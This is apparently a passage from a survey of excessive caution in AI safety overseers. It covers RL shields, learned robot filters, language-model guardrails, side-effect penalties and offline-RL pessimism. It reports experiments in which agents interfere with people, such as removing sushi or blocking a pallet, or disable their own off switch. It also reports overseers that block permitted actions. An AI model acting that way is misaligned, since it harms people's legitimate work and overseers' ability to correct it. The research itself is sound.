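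The shield then needs a threshold. An absolute threshold of 0.01 blocks every action with a risk above 1%, except that the safest action always stays available. A relative threshold δ allows an action when

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

Here a higher δ makes the shield stricter, unlike a higher absolute threshold, which makes it more permissive. Suppose three corridors have collision risks of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the first two. If the risks are 0, 0.0001 and 0.3 instead, it allows only the first for any δ above zero, because the right side of the formula is zero. A relative threshold therefore allows risk only when every action carries some, and otherwise blocks even the slightest risk as if intervening had no downside.

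Könighofer and colleagues compared absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 in a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its colour or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield blocks corridors where the risk of a collision is too high. The researchers trained a neural network for 270,000 steps in each of four settings: without a shield, with an ordinary shield at 0.01, and with "informed" shields at 0.01 and 0.5. An informed shield also takes 100 points from the agent for every action it blocks.

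They repeated this with two sets of rewards. A cautious agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. A reckless agent earned 10 per apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards gave the reckless agent more reason to approach the other snake.

During training, all the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. But the cautious agent's results show over-blocking directly. It did slightly worse with a threshold of 0.01 than with 0.5, because the stricter 0.01 shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the other snake time to finish its own.

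The permissive setting did badly once the researchers removed the shield. They played 1,000 games with each of the reckless agent's final policies, first without a shield and then with one set to 0.01.

| Setting during training | Wins without a shield | Average reward | Wins with a shield at 0.01 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield, 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
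| Informed shield, 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

The agent trained with the permissive shield won 129 fewer games by itself than the one trained without any shield. The cautious agent also did worse after training with a shield. It failed to learn to avoid collisions under the permissive shield, and under the strict informed shield it collided much less, but still more than the agent trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties come too early, for actions that might lead to a collision some steps later, so the agent has trouble connecting them with the danger. The size of the penalties may also matter. An action with a 2% chance of ending in defeat has an expected penalty of 2 points, but under the strict informed shield the penalty was 100.

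With the strict shield, no agent lost a game to a collision, however it had been trained. None of these final tests used a shield at 0.5, so they don't show how many collisions a permissive shield would allow in use.

### Shields that pay for interfering

Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, add an explicit charge for interference. Their shield oversees a neural network that controls traffic lights. It minimises the long-run average of

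w × (interference cost) + (1 − w) × (traffic cost),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. In most of their experiments, the interference cost is 1 for each command the shield changes, and the traffic cost at a junction is the difference between the number of cars waiting in the north–south direction and the number waiting east–west. Leaving later effects aside, the shield should change a command only if that lowers the traffic cost by more than w/(1 − w). This threshold is about 0.67 at w = 0.4, 1 at w = 0.5 and 4 at w = 0.8.

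Unlike the DESTA experiments, these vary only the charge. The researchers judged each shield by the total time cars spent waiting in a simulated city with two controlled junctions. When w was small, the shield changed more commands, and cars waited longer because the shield used a rough count of cars and made worse choices than the trained network. At w = 0.4, traffic flowed better than without a shield. From about w = 0.5 upward, the shield never changed a command.

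The best penalty depended on the conditions. In simulated rush-hour traffic, which the network had not trained on, shields helped for most values of w below 0.7. In another test, a badly trained network got stuck halfway through and left one road on red. A shield got the traffic moving again with only 20 changes.

This is good evidence that setting the penalty for intervening too low makes an overseer harmful, at least for traffic lights. But the harm at stake is a long queue rather than a catastrophe, and the shield's decisions are optimal only for the simplified model of the junction. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) also gives traffic-light shields separate penalties for poor performance and for interference.

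A fixed penalty per intervention still measures only how often a shield intervenes. The choice of replacement action also matters, and the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is free to replace a blocked action with any safe one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares ways of choosing the replacement in a cruise-control task.

| How the shield chooses | Interventions | Cost of driving |
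|---|---|---|
| At random among safe actions | 13.50 | 11,371 |
| To minimise interventions | 11.43 | 11,791 |
| To minimise cost | 17.43 | 10,768 |

The shield that intervened most had the lowest cost of the three. An agent that trained with the shield in place had a far lower cost than any of them, at 6,912.

### Learned filters for robots

A robot arm lifting an open bag is hard to model formally, so engineers instead train a safety filter, which predicts from data whether an action will lead to failure and switches to a backup policy if so. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a minimally restrictive version that accepts the robot's own commands well inside the safe region and switches to a safety controller at the boundary.

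A filter of this type can intervene late and still prevent the robot from completing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested one on a robot arm that picks up a bag using camera images. The arm spilled the contents when it ran without a filter. The filter prevented the spill but also kept the arm from lifting the bag.

They trace the problem to two features of the training. People label each image only as a failure or not, so the filter gives almost every action a similarly high safety score until just before something goes wrong. The filter also learns mostly from the backup policy's behaviour, which may never include grasping the bag, so its estimates are poor for the actions the task requires.

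Their replacement learns a safety score that changes gradually, using data that include the task policy's actions. It makes the smallest correction that keeps predicted safety from dropping too fast. The arm completed the task safely in 80% of attempts, up from 38%. The harm here came from the size of the interventions, so counting them would miss it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most safety filters make all-or-nothing interventions, and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this part of the design.

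Learned filters also have a version of the merged cells problem. The software compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and a filter that works from the latent can't distinguish two situations with the same numbers. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort recorded steps into cells of similar latents and actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a dangerous step. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded dangerous steps must refuse a whole cell if even one step in it is dangerous, so it refuses at least that share of the safe steps. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 safe steps share a cell with a dangerous step, the filter must refuse at least those 200.

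Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated navigation task. The first trains a safety classifier on the existing latent, the second uses the safety labels to train the latent itself, and the third adds a separate network that compresses the images for safety alone. The separate network had the lowest overlap. With all three designs held to the same limit on misses, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals.

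They set that limit with conformal calibration, a statistical method that picks the threshold from the classifier's scores on dangerous actions held back from training. To limit the chance of accepting a dangerous action to 5%, for example, they would need at least 19 of these held-back actions. The limit holds even if the classifier is badly trained, but a bad classifier typically refuses more safe actions. Two filters with the same certificate can therefore have very different rates of false blocks.

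Interventions can also cause problems later, because a filter that pushes a robot off its usual path can take it into situations that its training demonstrations hardly covered, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). The paper's remedy is to train on demonstrations that complete the task along several different paths. *FAITH* (2026) trains the robot's policy with the filter in place and rewards it only for the task, so that safety and reward do not compete. This helps the policy work with the filter but doesn't make the filter less cautious. FAITH's tests on a humanoid robot were only demonstrations, without statistics on safety.

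### Guardrails that steer language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies the same ideas to agents built on language models. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on the simulated consequences of actions. It predicts whether an action will lead to failure and, if so, substitutes a safer one. In the main test, a language model steers a car past two obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions.

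They measured how often each guardrail flagged an action as unsafe when the best possible recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, which is close to a rate of false blocks. They also measured how many of the truly unsafe actions each guardrail flagged.

| Guardrail | Recoverable actions it called unsafe | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 94% | 92% |
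| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 5% |
| ReGuard | 1% | 56% |

GPT-5 labeled nearly everything unsafe and Llama labeled nearly everything safe, so neither was much use for judging safety. ReGuard rarely blocked safe actions but missed 44% of the unsafe ones, because it overestimated its ability to recover. The general-purpose models had no special training for the task, and they are older than today's best.

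Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail whose only response to danger was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the car could crash. But the car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. A measure that counted only crashes would have ranked this guardrail first, even though a real car at speed would not immediately cease to be a hazard.

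In a further test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model, whenever it predicted danger. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something else.

| Driver | Successful trips, without and with ReGuard | Failures, without and with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
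| No special instructions | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

Pandya and colleagues point out that a good guardrail has to intervene often when the agent it protects is weak, so intervening on most steps is not necessarily excessive. Both drivers failed on more than half of their trips without help. ReGuard intervened more often with the second driver but prevented far fewer failures, because that driver could ignore it. In the rule for a single decision, this driver has a higher q, the risk that remains after an intervention, so the same penalty per intervention would justify fewer interventions.

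### The case for worst-case guarantees

Defenders of shields can reply that a shield has to block some harmless actions to guarantee safety, and that the guarantee is its whole purpose. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. If the shield allowed everything that usually turns out well, it could not guarantee that the car would never go over. They also argue that some model is unavoidable, because without one, nobody can know which actions are safe. In their experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most did better. The rules of such a shield also stay fixed once computed, so any unnecessary blocking is present from the start, and a designer can reduce it by refining the model.

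The reply is convincing when the harm is irreversible and the model is accurate, but less so when the model is coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues used exact models in both of their grid-world experiments, so their good results do not show what happens when an abstraction merges safe and dangerous states.

The guarantee also gives designers a reason to make their models too broad. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. A cautious designer avoids this by adding more and more possible behaviour to the abstraction, which can shrink the winning region but never enlarge it. A model that is too narrow can void the guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't count the false blocks caused by a model that is too broad, so the designer is in the same position as an overseer punished only for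 misses.

This defence doesn't apply to most learned filters, because they have no such guarantee. ReGuard and FAITH offer no formal guarantee, and the calibration that Mootz and colleagues use only limits the probability of a miss, provided that future dangers resemble the recorded ones. Accepting false blocks from these filters doesn't make safety certain, so their designers have to show that the blocks prevent more harm than they cause.

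## Agents penalised for side effects that stop others from acting

A shield or safety filter acts only on the guarded agent, but an overseer that can also act on the rest of the world might interfere with others too. If it is penalised whenever a certain kind of damage occurs, whoever caused it, its best policy may be to control everyone who could cause that damage. Researchers call this an interference incentive. They found it while studying side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to.

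A robot told to cross a room quickly might walk into a vase. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because that earns a large reward, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

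The agents in this research do their own tasks and don't oversee anyone. The research is still useful for understanding overseers, because its experiments include people the agents can obstruct.

### The sushi belt

One experiment simulates a sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that leaves the dish alone, or one that steps into the dish's square and knocks it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

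Suppose the baseline s′ is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so the penalty rises. If the sushi is lying beside the belt instead, the agent can still reach many of those states. The agent therefore gets a smaller penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

The agent did this under two of the three deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and mostly left it alone.

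A weaker penalty would not have solved the problem. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty. Since both routes earn the same reward, even a very small penalty determines which one the agent takes.

### Three baselines

The interference comes from the choice of baseline. With a starting-state baseline, every later change counts as the agent's doing, including someone else eating a meal.

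The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for it and has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a problem called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate it with a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. If the penalty is 2 per step and 17 steps remain, the agent loses 34 by leaving the vase alone. It scores higher if, after collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

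The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. One step later, the vase is already safe in the baseline, so the agent has no further penalty to offset.

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building gets no penalty when the vase lands, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to compare two simulations, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both. The agent then gets the penalty when it lets go of the vase, because the vase breaks only in the first simulation.

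### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues combined these baselines with three measures of deviation. The first, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), where R is 1 if the agent is in the baseline state, smaller the more steps the agent needs to reach that state, and 0 if the agent cannot reach it. Any irreversible change, however small, therefore produces the maximum deviation of 1.

Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

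d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

A room with two vases has four possible states. If we ignore travel time, the agent can bring about all four when both vases are intact, two when one is broken, and only one when both are broken. Relative to an intact room, breaking one vase therefore has a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both has 0.75. Unreachability gives 1 in each case.

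The third measure, attainable utility, comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It uses a set of other goals in place of the states and measures how much the agent's best possible score on each goal has risen or fallen.

A box test checks whether the agent distinguishes large changes from small ones. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. The table gives the results of all three tests, averaged over 20 training runs.

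| Baseline | Measure | Left the sushi alone | Left the rescued vase alone | Kept the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | In one version | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | In one version | Yes |
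| Inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes, in one version | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although the starting-state baseline normally causes interference, it doesn't in the first row because the agent in the sushi test can never return to the starting state, whatever it does. Unreachability is therefore always 1 and gives the agent no reason to prefer either route. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* comments that this is arguably the right behaviour for the wrong reason.

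With the inaction baseline, relative reachability avoided offsetting only when it ignored travel time and counted losses but not gains. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version did not penalise it, and the agent had nothing to offset.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built their measure into a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner explains that the designer specifies only part of the goal, such as crossing a room, and the method subtracts a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The agent's reward is

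R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅),

where Q_i(s, a) is the best total the agent can expect on goal i if it starts with action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The other goals in the experiments were random, and in one test as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect.

A large weight λ can also make the agent too cautious to be useful. In these tests, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, which leaves the agent unable to achieve any other goal. The fraction is then 1 and the reward after the penalty is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to combine the judgements of several overseers, and proves that with a large enough weight the agent always takes the default action.

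Turner and colleagues ran five tests. Two checked for ordinary side effects, and every version of the agent with a penalty avoided them, while an agent without one did not. Another was the vase test from the belt experiment. A fourth replaced the sushi with a pallet moving towards a person, and the agent could block the pallet. In the last, the agent could disable its own off switch before a shutdown.

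| Agent | Let the pallet through | Left the rescued vase alone | Left its off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | No | No |

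The agent without a penalty let the pallet through, so the safety measure caused the interference in this test. A comment on *Worrying about the vase whitelisting* suggests, as a general standard, that adding a safeguard to a well-behaved AI should not make it misbehave, and AUP with a starting-state baseline fails that standard.

The off switch matters for overseers too, because an overseer that disables it stops people from correcting its mistakes. Penalising an agent only for reducing what it can achieve doesn't discourage this, since an agent that stays on can achieve more than one that shuts down. Penalising increases as well does discourage it, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can also hinder changes that people want.

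### Would the agent act if it had no task?

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. With the task reward removed, an objective contains an interference incentive if the agent can score better on the safety part than it would by following a default such as staying idle.

One method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Suppose the world has two states and changes irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent prefers to prevent the change unless the second state is much more likely than the first to be the goal of a future task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second state has to be at least 100 times as likely.

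The remedy is to give full credit whenever the agent could complete the future task as quickly as it could have after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance. They also tested it on a new version of the sushi grid, in which interfering makes the agent's route longer. The agent interfered once per episode without the do-nothing baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

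The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor to a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. To do that, it would have to know what this visitor was going to do, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to give it that information outside a simulation.

Researchers also disagree about which inaction baseline is better. The 2018 paper favours the stepwise version, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses it. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start, because some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens a door to go shopping should close it behind itself, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline treats that as the default. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020),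 gives a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving a car accelerates towards a crossing, and from then on, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for accelerating whether or not it later brakes, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline brings back the rescued vase problem, but the designer can solve that by adding a task reward for every step on which the vase is intact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accept short-term offsetting but warn against undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have made decisions based on them.

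### Preventing violations and causing them

These results distinguish minimizing all violations in the world from minimizing only those the overseer causes, two objectives that are easy to confuse. Suppose an overseer controls the doors and machines in a workshop. Each year, the robot it guards causes two accidents and the human staff cause three. The overseer can stay idle, stop the robot's dangerous actions, or stop those actions and also lock out the staff. Assume that its interventions cause no accidents.

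| Accidents that count against the overseer | Idle | Stops the robot's dangerous actions | Also locks out the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Those the overseer causes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those the robot or the overseer causes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The objective in the first row rewards the overseer for locking out the staff. This is a different error from blocking too many of the robot's actions. Better risk estimates would not correct it, because the staff do cause accidents.

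The second row avoids this, and it resembles the rules developers write for agents themselves. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes "hard constraints" as high-stakes behaviours that Claude, the company's language model, should never engage in. Under that wording, the constraints limit what Claude does but don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things.

But an overseer exists to prevent harm caused by something else, so a penalty for its own effects can't be its whole objective. In the second row, the overseer has no reason to stop the robot. In reply to a question about her post, Krakovna writes that if someone dies while an agent does nothing, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. That is a reasonable way to define side effects, but an overseer has failed if it does nothing while the agent it oversees kills someone. A penalty for every change, like AUP's,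 would even discourage a rescue, because the rescued person would have died in the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also list unsafe inaction among the problems with inaction baselines.

The designer has to specify which harms an overseer should prevent, because no baseline can determine this. In both the sushi and vase tests, a belt carries an object towards its destruction, and the agent can take it off. People want the sushi eaten and the vase kept, which is the only reason that removing the sushi is interference and removing the vase is the task.

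The third row does so by limiting the overseer's responsibility to the robot and the overseer's own interventions. Stopping only the robot still scores the same as stopping it and locking out the staff, but a penalty for each intervention would break this tie. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* (2022) offers another approach, which is to train agents that have no incentive to control a chosen part of the world. This differs from training them to keep that part constant, which could itself lead to interference.

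However, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out a loophole in narrowing an agent's responsibility: an agent that is not responsible for what people do can get them to do damage for it. The post finds no value-free way to distinguish an agent that forces someone to break a vase from one whose action just happens to precede that person's decision to break it.

The workshop overseer could exploit this loophole without threats. If it stops the robot from lifting heavy crates, the staff may lift them by hand and injure themselves, and those injuries would be attributed to the staff's own actions. In the rule for a single decision, (p − q)L > c, the risk q after an intervention should therefore include the risk from whatever people do to finish the blocked work.

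## Assuming the worst about actions never tried

The rule for a single decision needs an estimate of p, the risk that a proposed action will do harm. If nobody has tried the action, the overseer has no results on which to base that estimate, so its designer has to decide what it should assume. Pessimism means assigning a low value, or a high risk, to actions on which there is little data. Designers deliberately add it to programs that learn from a fixed record and can't run their own trials. Excessive caution can also build up unintentionally when a filter gets outcome data only for the cases it lets through, as in the standard example of a bank's lending rule.

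### Why untried actions look too good

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a record of what some earlier policy did, such as logs of a robot's movements, without any new trials. The program estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following its policy. It learns by adjusting Q(s, a) to match the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the action its policy would take next.

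That next action may not be in the record, in which case a neural network estimates its value. The policy favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose three unrecorded actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates are 3, 5 and 7. The estimates are right on average, but the policy picks the action with the estimate of 7, which is 2 too high. The value of the previous situation includes the discounted 7, so most of this error carries over to it, and from there to earlier situations. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe this build-up of errors as the problem to solve.

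A program that could act would try the action, receive 5 and correct its estimate. In the classical offline setting, developers deploy the finished policy and it learns nothing further. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's preference for caution to this assumption. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes learners that can experiment from those that can't. A learner should inflate uncertain values if it can experiment, because that leads it to collect the missing data. Otherwise it should lower them, or it will confidently choose actions it knows little about, though lowering them makes it avoid those actions even when they are good.

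### The penalty in Conservative Q-Learning

The best-known pessimistic method is Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The program chooses its values to minimise

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

- The last term is ordinary learning. It averages over the record D and penalises values that differ from the target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next action.
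- E_μ[Q(s, a)] is the average value of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which usually stays close to the learner's current policy. Minimising it pushes down the values of the actions the learner favours.
- E_β[Q(s, a)] is the average value of the actions in the record. The minus sign means that the program pushes these values up.
- The weight α sets the strength of the pessimism.

If the program can store a separate value for every action, the result of each update is

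Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a) / β(a) − 1),

where μ(a) and β(a) are the probabilities of the action under μ and in the record. An action loses value if μ picks it more often than the record does, and gains value if μ picks it less often.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses once between route A, worth 5, and route B, worth 8. Route A makes up 90% of the recorded choices and route B 10%, and μ gives each route a probability of 50%. The estimated values are then 5 + 0.44α for A and 8 − 4α for B.

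| Weight α | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Route with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.22 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.7 | 5.31 | 5.20 | A |
| 1 | 5.44 | 4.00 | A |
| 2 | 5.89 | 0.00 | A |

When α is above about 0.68, the robot rejects B, the better route, even though the record isn't misleading about it. The penalty depends on an action's share of the record, not on how many times someone tried it, so B would still lose if the record held a million trips along it and nine million along A. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller α is enough to prevent overestimation when there is more data, but a designer who keeps α fixed doesn't get that benefit.

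In the full method, μ follows the learner's own policy, so the penalty changes with it. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under these values maximises its return on the recorded data minus α times a measure of its distance from the recorded behaviour. In the example, that policy takes route B with probability 0.1 + 0.135/α, up to a maximum of 1. It always takes B when α is 0.15 or less, 37% of the time when α is 0.5, and about 24% of the time when α is 1. The probability never falls below 10%, the rate in the record, however large α becomes.

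The caution helped in tests. Trained on only 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, while the two comparison methods each scored less than 400.

### How far the estimates fall below the truth

Kumar and colleagues also measured the pessimism directly, by subtracting the return a policy earned from the return its learner predicted. The table gives the results for a simulated hopping robot. A negative number means the learner was too pessimistic.

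| Who produced the record | CQL | CQL without the E_β term | Lowest estimate of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medium and an expert policy | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| A mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| A medium policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

The last column shows why the field accepts some pessimism. Even taking the lowest of 20 estimates gave predictions that were far too high. The middle column shows how much the form of the penalty matters. A penalty that only pushes values down makes them too low by two to twenty times as much as CQL's penalty does.

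Low estimates don't necessarily lead to bad choices. If every value is 43 too low, the ranking of the actions stays the same. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that if the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task, a learner can perform optimally in new situations however large the penalty is. Suppose a robot's left and right turns are mirror images. Lowering the value of both by 100 doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the record contains mostly left turns, CQL lowers the value of right turns more, and the robot learns a preference that the task doesn't justify. Adding mirrored copies of the recorded turns would restore the balance.

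Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider earlier penalties on unrecorded actions too harsh. Their method sets the value of such an action just below that of the best recorded action in the same situation. This stops the learner from choosing the action but keeps its value from collapsing. In practice, a second network imitates the recorded behaviour and proposes N actions, and the highest value among them becomes the target for unrecorded actions. Lyu, Ma and colleagues prove that an idealised version does at least as well as the policy that produced the record. The practical version beat recent methods on most of the simulated walking and running tasks they tried.

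In the warehouse example, this rule would leave route B at 8, because B is in the record. If nobody had taken B, the rule would set its value slightly below A's 5, and the robot would still reject it. The milder penalty helps actions that are rare in the record, but it can't be used to find out that an untried action is good.

Excessive pessimism is most visibly harmful when a learner trained on recorded data starts to act. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL's performance often drops sharply at that point. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL values it at 2. The program tries a poor action, receives 4 and then rates that action above the usual one. It recovers only after enough trials have raised its estimates to a realistic scale. In their measurements, performance recovered as the estimates were corrected.

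The remedy, Cal-QL, changes one line of the program. It stops lowering an action's value once it falls to the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the record. If the reference policy is worth 6 in the example, the usual action keeps a value of at least 6, and a result of 4 no longer looks attractive. Across 11 simulated robot tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 once the program could act, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99.

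The two programs start from nearly the same average score and differ only in the floor under the values, which is good evidence that the pessimism caused the loss. This evidence applies mostly to narrow records, such as a few demonstrations of one way to do the task. When Nakamoto and colleagues used a varied record, CQL's values were already realistic and the floor made almost no difference.

A more recent correction relies less on guesses. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) train on several recorded steps in a row instead of one step followed by an estimate, which keeps the values closer to what the recorded policy achieved. They report that the method reduces excessive pessimism, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the recorded policy, and consistently scores higher than single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set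 of offline tasks.

### A safety critic that overestimates risk

CQL is a learner that is pessimistic about its own possible actions, not an overseer that stops another agent from acting. Its pessimism also doesn't always favour safety. It pulls the policy towards recorded behaviour, so training on records of reckless driving would pull the policy towards recklessness.

Applying the same penalty to risk instead of reward can produce an overseer. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a "critic" that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They reverse the sign of CQL's penalty, so the critic raises the estimated risk of actions the agent's policy favours and lowers it for actions in the record, which here grows as the agent acts. If the policy picks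 an action 50% of the time and that action makes up 10% of the record, the formula from the warehouse example would add 4α to its estimated risk.

The agent draws an action from its policy, and the action runs only if its estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V).

Here χ is the highest failure probability per episode that the designer accepts, and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures and 0.0001 if V was 0.02. If V reaches 0.03, the threshold falls to zero, and practically no action can pass. The threshold is also zero at the start of training, because the algorithm initially sets V equal to χ. It rises again as failures become rarer.

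When the critic vetoes an action, the agent draws another. In practice, according to the paper, the program draws 100 actions and runs the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass, or among all 100 if none passes. Taken literally, this means the action with the lowest estimated risk always runs, whatever the threshold. The overseer would then interfere more than if it accepted the first action that passed.

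Training also uses the critic to keep the policy's average estimated risk within a limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update. The bound contains the term −Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ measures how much the critic overestimates risk. With γ = 0.99, an extra overestimate of 0.0001 lowers the bound by 0.01. As with EGPO and SAILR, the guarantee improves as the overseer becomes more cautious, and it includes no penalty for preventing safe actions.

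They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents earned similar or higher reward. Lowering χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ at 0, the agents failed quite a few times early on, because the critic learns what is dangerous only from failures and its first estimates are poor. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

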